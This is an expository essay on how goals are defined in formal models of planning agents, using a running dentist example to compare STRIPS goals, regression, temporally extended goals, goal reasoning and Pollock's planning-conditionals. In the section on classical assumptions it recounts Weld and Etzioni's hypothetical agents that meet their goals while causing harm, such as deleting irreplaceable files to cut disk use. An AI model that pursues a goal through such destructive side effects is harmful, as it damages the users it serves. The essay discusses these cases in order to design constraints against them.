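# What a goal is in formal models of planning agents

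## What a planning problem consists of

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding courses of action. A planning program, or planner, receives a description of the current situation, a list of the actions open to an agent, and a goal. It searches for a sequence of those actions that achieves the goal. The agent is whoever or whatever will carry out the actions, such as a delivery robot, a software process, or a person. Logicians and philosophers also use the word "goal" in formal theories of agency, which describe what it is to believe, want, choose and act. Planning researchers and these theorists can both write a goal down easily, but they disagree about what kind of thing it is.

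Planning research can often leave aside the question of what a goal is, because the goal is given. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) note in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* that most of this research takes the starting point, the actions and the goals as fully specified in advance. The question matters more when a plan goes wrong. In their running example, a truck has to deliver two packages but uses more fuel than expected along the way. It might now deliver only one package, or unload both short of their destinations, which Pozanco and colleagues call a reasonable compromise. Whether it is reasonable depends on the purpose of the original goal, which the goal's specification doesn't include.

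The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) traces the standard formulation of the planning problem to a technical report Herbert Simon wrote in 1966 and a version Saul Amarel published in 1968. Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* starts with an initial situation, a terminal situation, the feasible actions, and the constraints on when each action may occur. The solver has to find the shortest permissible sequence of actions that turns the initial situation into the terminal one. In Amarel's worked example, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The target is one complete situation, with every person and the boat on the right bank.

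Defining a goal as one complete state works for a puzzle in which the position of every piece matters. It works less well for ordinary errands, where most of the world's final state is irrelevant. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, but added that nobody could describe one completely, so a program would have to work with facts about situations instead. In one of their examples, John leaves the office, walks 17 blocks south, turns right and continues to Chestnut Street, and the task is to prove that he is then at home. The condition for success concerns only John's location. From then on, a goal could be a partial description that many different situations might fit.

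Present-day planners use a small model of the world, for which the modeller picks a handful of *fluents*, basic facts that can be true at one moment and false at another, such as whether a door is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with choosing the variables for a statistical model, and reports no known systematic account of how to do it well. A *state* specifies whether each fluent is true or false at one moment, so *n* fluents give 2ⁿ states. The usual shorthand for a state is the set of fluents that are true in it, with all others false.

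Actions lead from one state to another. In *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a deterministic action is a partial function: given a state, it yields the state that follows. "Partial" means that for some states it yields nothing, since an agent cannot perform every action everywhere: a robot cannot pick up an object that is nowhere near it. The *precondition* of an action specifies when the agent can perform it, and the *effect* specifies the state that results. Pozanco and colleagues spell this out for a widely used notation called STRIPS. Each action *a* has a list of fluents that must be true beforehand, a list that must be false, a set ADD(*a*) of fluents that it makes true and a set DEL(*a*) that it makes false. Performing *a* in state *s* gives the state

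γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∖ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*),

that is, *s* without the deleted fluents and with the added ones. Any fluent on neither list keeps its old value.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it is applicable if each action's precondition holds just before that action is performed. Running the plan produces a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, which *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, calls the trace of the plan. The plan solves the problem if the goal holds in the last state, *s*ₙ. The *null plan* has no actions, so its trace is the single state *s*₀, and it solves the problem exactly when the goal already holds there. *Classical planning* is the search for a plan that solves the problem when the planner knows the starting state and every action has a known effect.

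### The dentist example

A very small problem can show how the competing accounts of goals differ. A patient has a tooth that needs filling. The model has three fluents: *at-dentist*, *filled* (the tooth has a filling) and *pain*. All three are initially false, and the patient has three actions.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | nothing | at-dentist | nothing |
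| Drill | at-dentist | filled, pain | nothing |
| Wait | nothing | nothing | nothing |

This is a crude model of dentistry. It has no anaesthetic, the patient can never go home, and the pain never wears off. The model also has only one agent, the patient, so it treats "drill" as the patient's choice rather than something done to them.

Three fluents give 2³ = 8 states, but the patient can reach only three: the starting state, in which no fluent is true; the state after "go", in which only *at-dentist* is true; and the state after "go, drill", in which all three fluents are true. The other five include a filled tooth without pain, and pain in a patient who never left home. No plan leads to them, because *filled* and *pain* become true only together and only at the dentist's, and no action makes a fluent false again.

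"Reach" here means that some sequence of permitted actions ends in exactly that state, which is the sense Amarel gave to attainability. Pozanco and colleagues use a looser test, which counts a set of fluents as reachable if some plan ends in a state that includes it. All eight sets would pass that test, since the state after drilling includes them all. The looser test suits partial descriptions, where an omitted fluent may take either value, while the stricter one suits complete states, where an omitted fluent is false.

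### Propositions and possible worlds

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines a *proposition* as the set of outcomes in which it holds. If the outcomes are states, then "the tooth is filled" is the set of the four states in which *filled* is true, whatever the values of the other two fluents. Any set of states counts as a proposition. Each of the eight states in the dentist example is either in a given set or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 propositions, including the empty set, which is true in no state, and the set of all eight states, which is true in every state.

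Counting sets ignores differences of wording. "The patient is in pain or is not" and "the tooth is filled or is not" are two sentences but one proposition, because both are true in all eight states. Philosophers regard this as a defect when the definition is used to explain meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* points out that David Lewis's version allows only one necessary truth, so "all red things have a color" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are the same proposition. This matters little for a planner, because two sentences that are true in the same states call for the same plans. There are also only finitely many propositions, though infinitely many sentences express them.

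A language for stating goals may cover only a few of the 256 propositions. Pozanco and colleagues define a goal as a set of fluents that must all be true at the end. Three fluents allow eight such goals, and the plan "go, drill" achieves all of them. The patient would presumably like a filled tooth and no pain, but this is not among the eight because a goal cannot require a fluent to be false. The textbook's section *Initial States and Goals* allows a goal to fix any feature as true or false and leave the rest open. That gives 3³ = 27 goals, including a filled tooth and no pain. If the goal can be any logical formula, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, all 256 propositions are available, including the 128 that already hold at the start and so need no plan.

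Two states satisfy the goal of a painless filling, and the patient can reach neither. A planner with this goal can report only that no plan exists. Wellman and Doyle make the general complaint that a goal divides the possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, which gives no guidance when no plan can satisfy it. Staying at home with a bad tooth and leaving the dentist with a sore but mended one both count as failures, and the goal does not rank one above the other.

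The five unreachable states keep the propositions "the tooth is filled" and "the patient is in pain" distinct. *Filled* and *pain* have the same value in each of the three reachable states, so a model with only those states would have a single proposition for both. Nobody could then have one as a goal without having the other, which is the root of a long dispute about foreseen side effects.

So far an outcome has been the state in which a plan ends. Wellman and Doyle mention that it can also be the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime, which is close to what philosophers usually mean by a *possible world*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with examples of how history might have gone differently, such as stars never lighting or won battles being lost, and treats each complete way for things to go as a single all-inclusive world.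 Some logicians also apply the term to momentary states, but here it means a whole history unless otherwise noted.

In the dentist example, suppose the patient has time for exactly two actions. Five sequences are applicable: go-go, go-drill, go-wait, wait-go and wait-wait. They produce only four different histories, because going again after arriving leaves the patient in the same state as waiting. The histories produced by go-wait and wait-go both end with the patient at the dentist's and the tooth untouched. But "the patient arrives at the first step" is true only in the go-wait history, so this proposition about histories cannot be expressed as a set of final states.

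How much this matters depends on what the agent cares about. Wellman and Doyle require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and may be able to affect. A patient who minds only about the tooth can make do with final states, but one who also minds sitting in the waiting room needs histories. The textbook sorts goals along similar lines:

- An *achievement goal* must be true in the final state.
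- A *maintenance goal* must be true in every state the agent passes through.
- A *transient goal* must be true somewhere along the way.
- A *resource goal* is to use as little of something as possible, such as fuel or time.

The plan "go, drill" satisfies "at the dentist's with the tooth unfilled" as a transient goal, because it holds after the first step, but fails it as an achievement goal. The goal "no pain" rules out drilling whether it must hold throughout or only at the end, because nothing in the model relieves pain once it has begun. The resource goal differs from the others because it sets a quantity to minimise, which no single set of states or histories captures without a threshold.

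### Desire and commitment

Nothing in a set of states or histories makes it anyone's goal, and most of the 256 propositions in the dentist example are things no patient would ever aim at. The literature offers five answers to what a goal is. It may be a proposition that the planner's user has singled out and that the plan must make true. It may be a desire, so that the agent prefers outcomes in which the proposition holds to otherwise similar outcomes in which it fails. It may be what holds in all the possible worlds that the agent has chosen to pursue. It may be a role in a plan, which a condition has when one step establishes it because a later step, or the end of the plan, requires it. Or it may be something an observer attributes to the agent because doing so explains the agent's behaviour.

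These answers differ partly because "goal" had two meanings from early on. In an MIT doctoral dissertation, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) complained that researchers in artificial intelligence used the word sometimes for a desire and sometimes for an *intention*, something the agent is committed to. Doyle had looked in many places for an explanation of the term and found none.

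Desires and intentions are satisfied in different ways. A desire has roughly the content "condition X obtains", so it is satisfied however X comes about. An intention has roughly the content "I take some action to attain X by way of carrying out this very intention", a formula that Doyle drew from the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Searle. Suppose a patient intends to get a tooth filled by going to the surgery, but a travelling dentist fills it at the patient's home, unasked. The desire for a filled tooth is satisfied, but the intention played no part. If the patient instead sets out and finds the surgery shut, Doyle would count the intention as at least partly satisfied, because the patient acted on it, but the desire remains unsatisfied.

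Desires also vary in strength, and other things being equal, an agent will form intentions to pursue the stronger desire first. Doyle denied that intentions have strengths. He held that they can only have an order of priority, as when a patient intends to go to the dentist before submitting to the drill. Both desires and intentions can be more or less tenacious, but tenacity doesn't always match strength, since an agent may give up a strong desire more readily than a weak one.

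Doyle's practical reason for distinguishing desires from intentions was that a program has to revise its plans in light of their results. Normally, an effect is both desired and intended. An effect that is intended but not desired comes from compulsion, one that is desired but not intended is luck, and one that is neither is an error or an unwanted side effect. A lucky effect may be worth building a new procedure around, whereas an error means the old procedure needs repair. A program with a single category of "goal" could not sort its results this way, so Doyle dropped the word and wrote only of desires and intentions.

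Eleven years later, Wellman and Doyle took up the term "goal" again. In most planning systems, they wrote, a goal both expresses that a state is desirable and, when adopted, represents some commitment to pursuing that state. They formalized only the desirability, and acknowledged that this was only part of how planners use goals. For the commitment, they referred readers to the theory of intention that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published in 1990.

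## The view that a goal is a proposition to be made true

Most planning research takes a goal to be a proposition that the plan must make true, and McDermott (1999) defines the classical planning problem in these terms. The proposition can come from anyone, for any reason. If the goal is for a patient to have a filling, for example, the planner needs only a specification of which states count as success, not the patient's reasons for wanting the filling.

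The notation called STRIPS takes its name from a program that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed for a robot that moved around and rearranged objects. They wrote goals in first-order logic, a formal language with variables and with symbols for "all" and "some". The task "push a box to place b" became

(∃u)(BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

or "there is something that is a box and is at b". The English sentence names an action, but the formula describes only a result, so any box will do and it need not have been pushed. The program has succeeded when a theorem prover can derive the formula from the description of the final situation.

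Stating goals this way has several advantages. Anyone can check a plan by working out its final state and testing the formula there, without knowing how the planner found the plan. The user can also leave open whatever doesn't matter. For example, a Stanford University textbook on logic programming gives a goal for a world of toy blocks in which some block rests on a second block, which rests on a third. Any three blocks will do, and the others can be anywhere. The same planner can also work in a new domain once someone describes that domain's actions in the standard format. Nilsson and Fikes wanted users to be able to define new actions easily, and expected the program to solve more problems as its stock of actions grew.

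Later planners mostly use a narrower language for goals. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) defines a goal as a conjunction of *literals* that can all be true together, where a literal is a fluent or its negation. If G⁺ is the set of fluents that the goal requires to be true and G⁻ the set that it requires to be false, then a state *S*, written as the set of its true fluents, satisfies the goal exactly when

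G⁺ ⊆ *S* and G⁻ ∩ *S* = ∅.

For a painless filling, G⁺ is {*filled*} and G⁻ is {*pain*}. The state after "go, drill" does not satisfy this goal because *filled* is true but *pain* is too. *Parameterized Complexity of Optimal Planning* uses the same kind of goal. Goals of this kind cannot express "some box is at b" when there are several boxes, since that is a disjunction. However, a planner can compare them directly with the lists of what each action makes true and false.

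### Working backwards from the goal

One way to use those lists is to start at the goal and ask what would have to be true just before the last action. *Goal Regression*, a paper on how rational agents construct plans, traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the rule for literal goals in its section *Regression Planning*. An action *a* can be the last step towards a goal *g* if it is useful and possible. It is useful if at least one of its effects is part of *g*. It is possible if none of its effects contradicts *g* and the condition needed beforehand doesn't contradict itself. That condition is

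precondition(*a*) ∪ (*g* ∖ effects(*a*)),

which is everything *a* requires, plus whatever parts of *g* it doesn't achieve. This set becomes a subgoal, and the planner repeats the procedure until it reaches a subgoal that already holds at the start.

For the patient whose goal is {*filled*}, the search runs as follows:

1. The tooth is unfilled at the start, so the planner needs a last action. Only "drill" makes *filled* true. It requires *at-dentist*, and no other part of the goal remains, so the subgoal is {*at-dentist*}.
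2. The patient is not at the dentist's at the start. Only "go" makes *at-dentist* true, and it requires nothing, so the new subgoal is the empty set.
3. The empty set contains no condition that could fail, so it holds at the start and the search ends. The planner found the actions last to first, so the plan is "go, drill".

The calculation doesn't involve *pain*, because it isn't part of the goal and no action requires it. The goal {*pain*} would produce the same subgoals and the same plan, so it is impossible to tell from the plan alone which of the two goals the patient had.

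If the goal is a painless filling, "Drill" cannot be the last action, because it fills the tooth but also causes pain. No other action achieves either half of the goal. A planner searching backward can therefore report that there is no plan after examining only the goal, whereas a search forward from the start would have to visit all three reachable states.

Larger problems can be much harder, even with goals this simple. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method for such problems can take exponentially long. The proof translates any computation with limited memory into a planning problem whose goal is the single fluent *accept*. Even a single goal can expand into many subgoals. Planning remains PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two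 preconditions and two effects, and limiting the number of literals in the goal helps only if each action also has at most one precondition, as in the dentist example. Bylander left open the exact difficulty when each action has one precondition and one effect, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026) revisits this case.

One planner can therefore accept every domain that fits the format, but there is no guarantee that it will answer in a reasonable time. Bylander found this discouraging for general-purpose planning. McDermott's experiments were more encouraging. His planner used regression to estimate the remaining work, ignoring conflicts between subgoals, and solved many classical problems with very little search, though it worked better in some domains than in others.

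### What the classical model assumes

In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues take eight simplifying assumptions of classical planning from a 2004 textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso. They add a ninth that the textbook left unstated, that goals are static.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Finite model | There are finitely many states |
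| Static world | Only the agent's actions change the state |
| Full observability | The agent knows the state completely |
| Determinism | An action has at most one possible result in each state |
| Restricted goals | The goal is a state or a set of states, and any sequence of actions that ends in one of them is a solution |
| Sequential plans | A plan is a finite sequence of actions |
| Implicit time | Actions take no time |
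| Offline planning | The planner ignores any change that happens while it is planning |
| Static goals | The goal never changes |

The first consequence of the assumption of restricted goals is that only the final state matters. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could respect Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. One of their examples is the standing instruction never to handle a gun. A goal about the final state cannot express this instruction if the agent can pick up the gun and put it back where it was.

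Restricted goals also make success all or nothing, which Wellman and Doyle criticized. The Stanford textbook acknowledges that some states may be more desirable than others, but it classifies them only as desirable or undesirable to keep the discussion simple.

All plans that succeed also count as equally good. The Stanford textbook gives three solutions to a sliding-tile puzzle, with four, six and eight moves, and all three meet its definition of a complete plan. The extra moves are harmless there, but Weld and Etzioni describe plans that achieve their goals and cause harm. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable files with no backup. A common remedy is to give each action a cost and look for the plan with the lowest total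 cost. The definition that Cardona-Rivera and colleagues use includes such costs, set to 1 unless otherwise stated. This makes "go, drill" better than "wait, go, drill", but it wouldn't have saved the files, because backing them up first takes an extra step.

The static-world assumption rules out interference. In the textbook's section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a robot that has picked up coffee keeps it until delivery, which implies that nobody can steal it. If somebody can, a plan may fail even though every action in it works as described. A goal may also come true without the agent's help, as when the travelling dentist fills the patient's tooth at home. This can't happen in a static world, because only the agent's own actions can make a fluent true if it was false at the start. The classical model therefore hides one of the differences between a desire and an intention,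 which may partly explain why planning researchers could use "goal" for both.

Finally, the goal comes from outside the agent and stays fixed. If the goal requires delivering two packages, the truck that is running out of fuel cannot switch to delivering one. A person has to notice the problem and write a new goal.

### Goals about whole histories

A goal can still be a proposition if it concerns the whole history of a plan. The textbook's achievement, maintenance and transient goals are all of this kind. The rule against handling a gun is a maintenance goal because it applies in every state. According to the textbook, such goals are often about safety.

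Maintenance goals have an awkward feature: if the condition is already false at the start, no plan can satisfy the goal. Weld and Etzioni avoided this by measuring harm against the starting state. Their condition *dont-disturb*(*C*) requires that whatever instances of *C* are true at the start remain true after every action. In symbols, for every step *j* of the plan and every choice θ of objects for the variables in *C*,

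if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ then Wⱼ ⊨ *C*θ,

where W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after step *j*, and ⊨ means "implies". Suppose *C* requires all of a user's files to be private and one is already public. The agent doesn't have to fix that file, but it must not expose any others. It follows that a user can never give the agent *dont-disturb* conditions that contradict each other, because the null plan satisfies them all. With ordinary constraints of this kind, no program can always determine whether they are consistent.

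The planner enforces a *dont-disturb* condition whenever it considers a new action. In the disk example, the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Deleting a file violates this unless there is a copy, so the planner has up to four options:

- *Disavow* the harm, if the damaging effect was already true at the start.
- *Confront* it, if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by preventing those circumstances.
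- *Evade* it by making another part of the condition true, here by copying the file to tape.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The file exists and deletion always removes it, so only the last two options are open.

Some disturbances are acceptable if the agent cleans up afterwards. The condition *restore*(*C*) requires every instance of *C* that is true at the start to be true again at the end, unless the goal itself contradicts it. For example, an agent that uncompresses a file to print it should compress it again. The planner first finds a plan for the main goal and then adds clean-up goals, giving up any that it cannot achieve. In Weld and Etzioni's strict ranking, *dont-disturb* conditions override the user's goal, which overrides *restore* conditions.

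The ranking matters in the dentist example. If the patient's condition is *dont-disturb*(no pain), the planner rejects drilling and the tooth stays unfilled. If it is *restore*(no pain), the planner generates the plan "go, drill", adds the clean-up goal of ending the pain, finds no action that does so, and keeps the plan anyway. The patient dislikes pain in both cases, and whoever writes the condition has to decide whether that dislike is stronger than the wish for a filling.

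Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function, which would rate how good each state is, but a planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Their planner stops at the first plan that satisfies the goal and the constraints, so it can miss a tidier one. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one makes a mess that nothing can clean up, the planner may choose the messy one, because it ignores tidiness until it has a plan. The two conditions also don't cover resources that a plan legitimately uses up. For example, an omelette requires broken eggs, and minimizing how many are broken could again mean comparing every plan.

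A more general approach is to write the goal in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza introduced *temporally extended goals* of this kind in 1996. They can express deadlines and required orders, such as confirming a hotel before booking a flight. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and ○ means "at the next moment". A patient who hates waiting rooms could have the goal

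◇*filled* ∧ □(*at-dentist* → (*filled* ∨ ○*filled*)).

This formula means that the tooth is filled at some moment, and that at every moment when the patient is at the dentist's, the tooth is either filled already or filled at the next moment. The plan "go, drill" satisfies it, and so does "wait, go, drill", because the patient waits at home. The plan "go, wait, drill" does not, because the patient waits at the dentist's. All three plans end in the same state, so no goal about final states could distinguish them.

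Such a goal can often be turned back into a classical one. In *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, Baier and McIlraith (2006) build an automaton from the formula, which follows the sequence of states and tracks how far the plan has satisfied the formula, and add its record to the planning problem. The dentist example needs only one extra fluent, *kept-waiting*, which becomes true if the patient is at the dentist's with an unfilled tooth and does anything other than drill. The goal is then an ordinary conjunction of literals, *filled* and not *kept-waiting*, tested in the final state. On standard benchmarks, their method consistently outperformed TLPLAN, a planner that works with temporal formulas directly, often by orders of magnitude.

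A final state records only as much of the past as the modeller's fluents capture, and the modeller can add more fluents. This weakens the objection that classical goals ignore everything before the final state. But such goals still divide histories into successes and failures, and someone still has to write them before the agent starts.

### Goals that change during the run

*Goal reasoning* is the study of agents that adopt, revise and abandon goals while they act. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues observe that most of this research uses settings complicated by hidden information or unexpected events, which makes it hard to isolate what changing a goal requires. They chose adventure games to stay as close as possible to classical planning. The player explores a small world with commands such as "open", "pick up" and "give", every command has a predictable result, and nothing happens until the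 player acts. But other characters give the player quests during the game, and a classical planner has no systematic way to adopt one.

To describe such changes, they define a *goal transition system* ⟨Σ, *G*, *R*, β⟩. Σ is the usual model of states and actions, and *G* is the set of possible goals. *R* is a set of *refinements*, which change goals in the way that actions change states. Each refinement *r* has a precondition, a list ADD(*r*) of conditions to add to the goal and a list DEL(*r*) of conditions to remove. If the current goal *g* and the current state *s* together meet the precondition, the new goal is

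β(*g*, *r*, *s*) = (*g* ∖ DEL(*r*)) ∪ ADD(*r*),

and otherwise the goal stays as it was. An agent with no goal can acquire one by a refinement that only adds conditions, which is called *goal formulation*. In *goal change*, a refinement removes the old goal and puts another in its place. In the adventure game, a "fetch quest" refinement applies when the player meets a character who wants an item, and adds the goal that the character has it. An ordinary planner can then work out how to find the item and hand it over.

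The classical model specifies which states can follow which, and the goal transition system specifies which goals can follow which. Changing goals in this way differs from producing subgoals, which planners have always done. The patient's planner adopts {*at-dentist*} as a subgoal only as a means to the filling, whereas a refinement can remove the filling from the goal.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also suggest when an agent should reconsider its goal. The designer specifies *invariant conditions* that the agent has to maintain, and when one is broken, the agent checks whether its goal needs to change. They call these problems open, unlike the closed problems of classical planning, whose goals are fixed in advance. They cite a contrary view from Paredes and Ruml, who argued in 2017 that goal reasoning is only planning at several levels of abstraction. The invariants lend this view some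 support, because they are also set from outside and stay fixed, like a classical goal at a higher level of abstraction. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues leave the algorithms and the full theory of invariants to later work, so their definitions don't settle whether goal reasoning is distinct from planning.

A refinement could help the patient who wants a painless filling by removing "no pain" from the goal when no plan can achieve both parts. This leaves {*filled*}, which "go, drill" achieves. But another refinement could remove *filled* instead and leave "no pain", which the null plan achieves at once. Both are legitimate goal transitions, and nothing in the system makes one better than the other, so the designer has to decide which part of the goal the patient would rather give up.

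## Why allowing any proposition as a goal makes planning trivial

On the classical view, "the tooth is filled" and "the patient is not in pain" can both be goals, and so can much stranger conditions. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Planning*, describe planning as working out how to make "an arbitrary condition true", and call that condition the goal. If any condition can be a goal, planning becomes trivial in three ways. Most goals are easy to achieve, and half of them need no action at all. Every action becomes relevant to every goal, so working backwards no longer narrows the search. And a planner may approve a plan that can fail, just because someone has restated one of its subgoals.

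### Most goals are easy to achieve

In the dentist example, the patient can achieve a goal exactly when the goal's set of states contains at least one of the three reachable states. The shortest plan depends on which of those three the set contains.

| Shortest plan | What the set contains | Propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Null plan | The starting state | 128 |
| Go | The state after "go", but not the starting state | 64 |
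| Go, drill | The state after "go, drill", but neither of the earlier two | 32 |
| No plan | None of the three | 32 |

The numbers come from repeated halving. Half of all sets contain the starting state, half of the rest contain the state after "go", and half of what then remains contain the state after "go, drill". The last row covers the 2⁵ = 32 subsets of the five unreachable states. The patient can achieve 224 of the 256 propositions, 128 of them by doing nothing and 96 by acting.

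This problem is worse in larger models. An agent that can reach *r* states can achieve all but one in 2ʳ propositions, so with ten reachable states it can achieve all but one in 1,024. Half of all propositions already hold at the start, whatever the size of the model.

It is also easy to turn an impossible goal into one that already holds. A painless filling is one of the 32 propositions that no plan achieves, but "the patient has a painless filling or the tooth is unfilled" is true before the plan begins. Adding "or" and any statement that is already true does this to every goal. Observers also face a problem, because every plan ends in a state that belongs to 128 propositions, so any behaviour achieves some goal.

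None of this is a fault in a planner whose user supplies sensible goals. *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), by the philosopher John Pollock, treats the null plan as the degenerate case of ordinary planning. The counts matter to anyone who defines a goal as whatever proposition a plan makes true, because that definition gives the patient's goal of a filled tooth the same standing as a great many other propositions that the same plan happens to satisfy.

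One possible fix is to require that a goal be false at the start. This rules out the 128 propositions that already hold, but some of those are sensible goals, such as staying out of pain. The requirement also allows some odd goals. "The patient is at the dentist's or has a painless filling" is false at the start, and the patient can achieve it by sitting in the waiting room.

### Every action is relevant to every goal

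A planner that works backwards needs to know which actions could contribute to a goal. Pollock expresses this knowledge in *planning-conditionals*, which have the form

(*A*/*C*) ➤ *G*.

In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998), Pollock explains that such a conditional means that doing *A* when *C* is true would make *G* true. A planner working backwards from *G* adopts *C* as its next subgoal. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock gives this rule as program code, and nothing in the code limits what *C* may be.

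If *C* can be any proposition, it can be "doing *A* would result in *G*". The conditional is then true for any *A* and *G*, because it reduces to "if doing *A* would result in *G*, then doing *A* results in *G*". In a model with states, this *C* is the set of states from which *A* leads to a state where *G* holds, and such a set exists for every action and goal. In the dentist example, the conditions are as follows.

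| Last action | Condition for "the tooth is filled" | Condition for a painless filling |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The tooth is already filled | The patient already has a painless filling |
| Drill | The patient is at the dentist's | Impossible |
| Wait | The tooth is already filled | The patient already has a painless filling |

All these entries are correct, but only one is useful. With the textbook's rule for literal goals, the planner had to consider only drilling. Without that rule, it has three candidates at each step, so it has 3ᵏ sequences to consider after working back *k* steps. It could discard subgoals that merely repeat the original goal, but it would first have to recognise the repetition, which is a hard problem when formulas can take any form.

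The subgoal is even less useful to an agent that has to learn what its actions do. Someone who wants the tooth filled and is considering whistling gets the subgoal "bring it about that whistling would result in a filled tooth", which contains no information about teeth or whistling.

Pollock requires planning-conditionals to express laws of nature, but this does not exclude all such cases, because a conditional that is true by definition can meet the requirement. Pollock counts a generalization as a law if it is physically necessary and its condition is physically possible, and anything true by definition is physically necessary. An accidental regularity does not qualify. If the only green-eyed mathematician named Bartholemew dislikes coffee, giving another green-eyed mathematician that name will not make them dislike it. Requiring a possible condition rules out drilling as a way to get a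 painless filling, but it does not rule out going or waiting.

Pollock also requires the condition to concern an earlier time than the goal. This requirement might rule out "Doing *A* would result in *G*", which arguably concerns both times. But many ordinary preconditions are also partly about what would happen later. Saying that a drill is in working order, for example, is partly saying what would happen if someone switched it on. If all such conditions were banned, the planner would lose a good deal of useful knowledge.

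### A faulty plan can pass the check

Pollock's main example concerns goals with several parts. A planner usually makes a separate plan for each part and merges them, leaving steps unordered when their order doesn't seem to matter. The merged plan is good only if it works in every order still allowed. To check this, the planner records a *causal link* whenever one step establishes a condition that a later step needs. If another step could come between those two and destroy the condition, the plan needs repair.

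Pollock states the example in letters, but the dentist example has the same structure if we add to it. Suppose the patient also has to go home to feed a cat, and a dentist sometimes makes home visits.

| Pollock's symbol | Enlarged dentist example |
|---|---|
| A₁ | Go to the dentist's |
| A₂ | Drill |
| A₃ | Go home and feed the cat |
| C₂ | The patient is at the dentist's |
| C₃ | A dentist is visiting the patient's home |
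| G₁ | The tooth is filled |
| G₂ | The cat is fed |

A₁ brings about C₂. A₂ brings about G₁ if C₂ or C₃ holds. A₃ brings about G₂ but makes C₂ false. (In the original, A₁ and A₃ have preconditions of their own, C₁ and D₁, which are true at the start.) The goal is both G₁ and G₂.

The plan for the tooth is "go, drill", with a causal link recording that going establishes C₂ for drilling. The plan for the cat is "feed". The merged plan leaves open when to feed the cat, so the planner checks the link. It finds that feeding the cat between going and drilling would destroy C₂, so it requires the patient to feed the cat either before going or after drilling.

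Now suppose that the planner may use "C₂ or C₃" as a subgoal:

1. Going makes C₂ true, so it also makes "C₂ or C₃" true.
2. Drilling works if C₂ holds and works if C₃ holds, so it works whenever "C₂ or C₃" holds.
3. The planner can therefore record that going establishes "C₂ or C₃" for the drilling.
4. Feeding the cat makes C₂ false, but it doesn't follow that "C₂ or C₃" is false. The planner finds nothing wrong with the link.

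The actions are the same as before, but the planner now also accepts the order "go, feed, drill". A patient who follows this order is at home after feeding the cat, and normally no dentist is there to do the drilling.

The planner misses the fault only because it lacks some information. Pollock doesn't specify whether C₃ holds at the start. A planner that knew no dentist was visiting, and could assume that none would turn up, could work out that feeding the cat leaves both C₂ and C₃ false. In a classical model with complete information, the planner could also simulate each order and see that drilling is impossible in one of them. Pollock was interested in agents that never have complete information and have to reason about the consequences of their actions as they plan, and a vaguer subgoal can keep these agents from noticing a real danger.

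A second example from Pollock shows how a planner could approve every plan for every goal. You throw a ball at a target on a wall, and the ball then drops into one of two empty buckets, but you cannot predict which. The goal is to hit the target and have both buckets empty afterwards. The throw has the effect "the buckets are not both empty". It has no known effect on either bucket individually, so a planner that assumes things stay as they are will expect bucket 1 to be empty and bucket 2 to be empty. It can then infer that both buckets are empty and also that they are not both empty. In standard logic a contradiction implies every proposition, so a single throw would count as achieving any goal.

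Pollock's solution, *collective undermining*, is to drop the expectation about each bucket, since one of the two must be wrong and nothing indicates which. But "the buckets are not both empty" implies "it is not true that both buckets are empty and the ball is red", so without a further restriction the planner would also stop expecting the ball to stay red. Pollock therefore cancels only the expectations needed to produce the conflict.

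### Subgoals that can be expected to last

A planner that establishes a condition now and relies on it later assumes that the condition will last. Pollock points out that nobody believes the world stands still except where the plan changes it. What people have is a presumption, which they give up when there is evidence against it, that a particular condition will stay as it is. The presumption works for some propositions and fails for others. Pollock calls the ones for which it works *temporally projectible*, and adopts this principle:

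If *P* is temporally projectible and *t*₀ is earlier than *t*₁, then believing that *P* is true at *t*₀ is a reason to believe that *P* is true at *t*₁, though other evidence can defeat that reason. The reason weakens as the interval between *t*₀ and *t*₁ grows.

In the version that Pollock programmed, the strength of the reason after an interval Δ*t* is

2(ρ^Δ*t* − 0.5),

where ρ is a number slightly below 1. The strength starts at 1 and falls to 0, and the program stops using the presumption after 693 units of time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.999.

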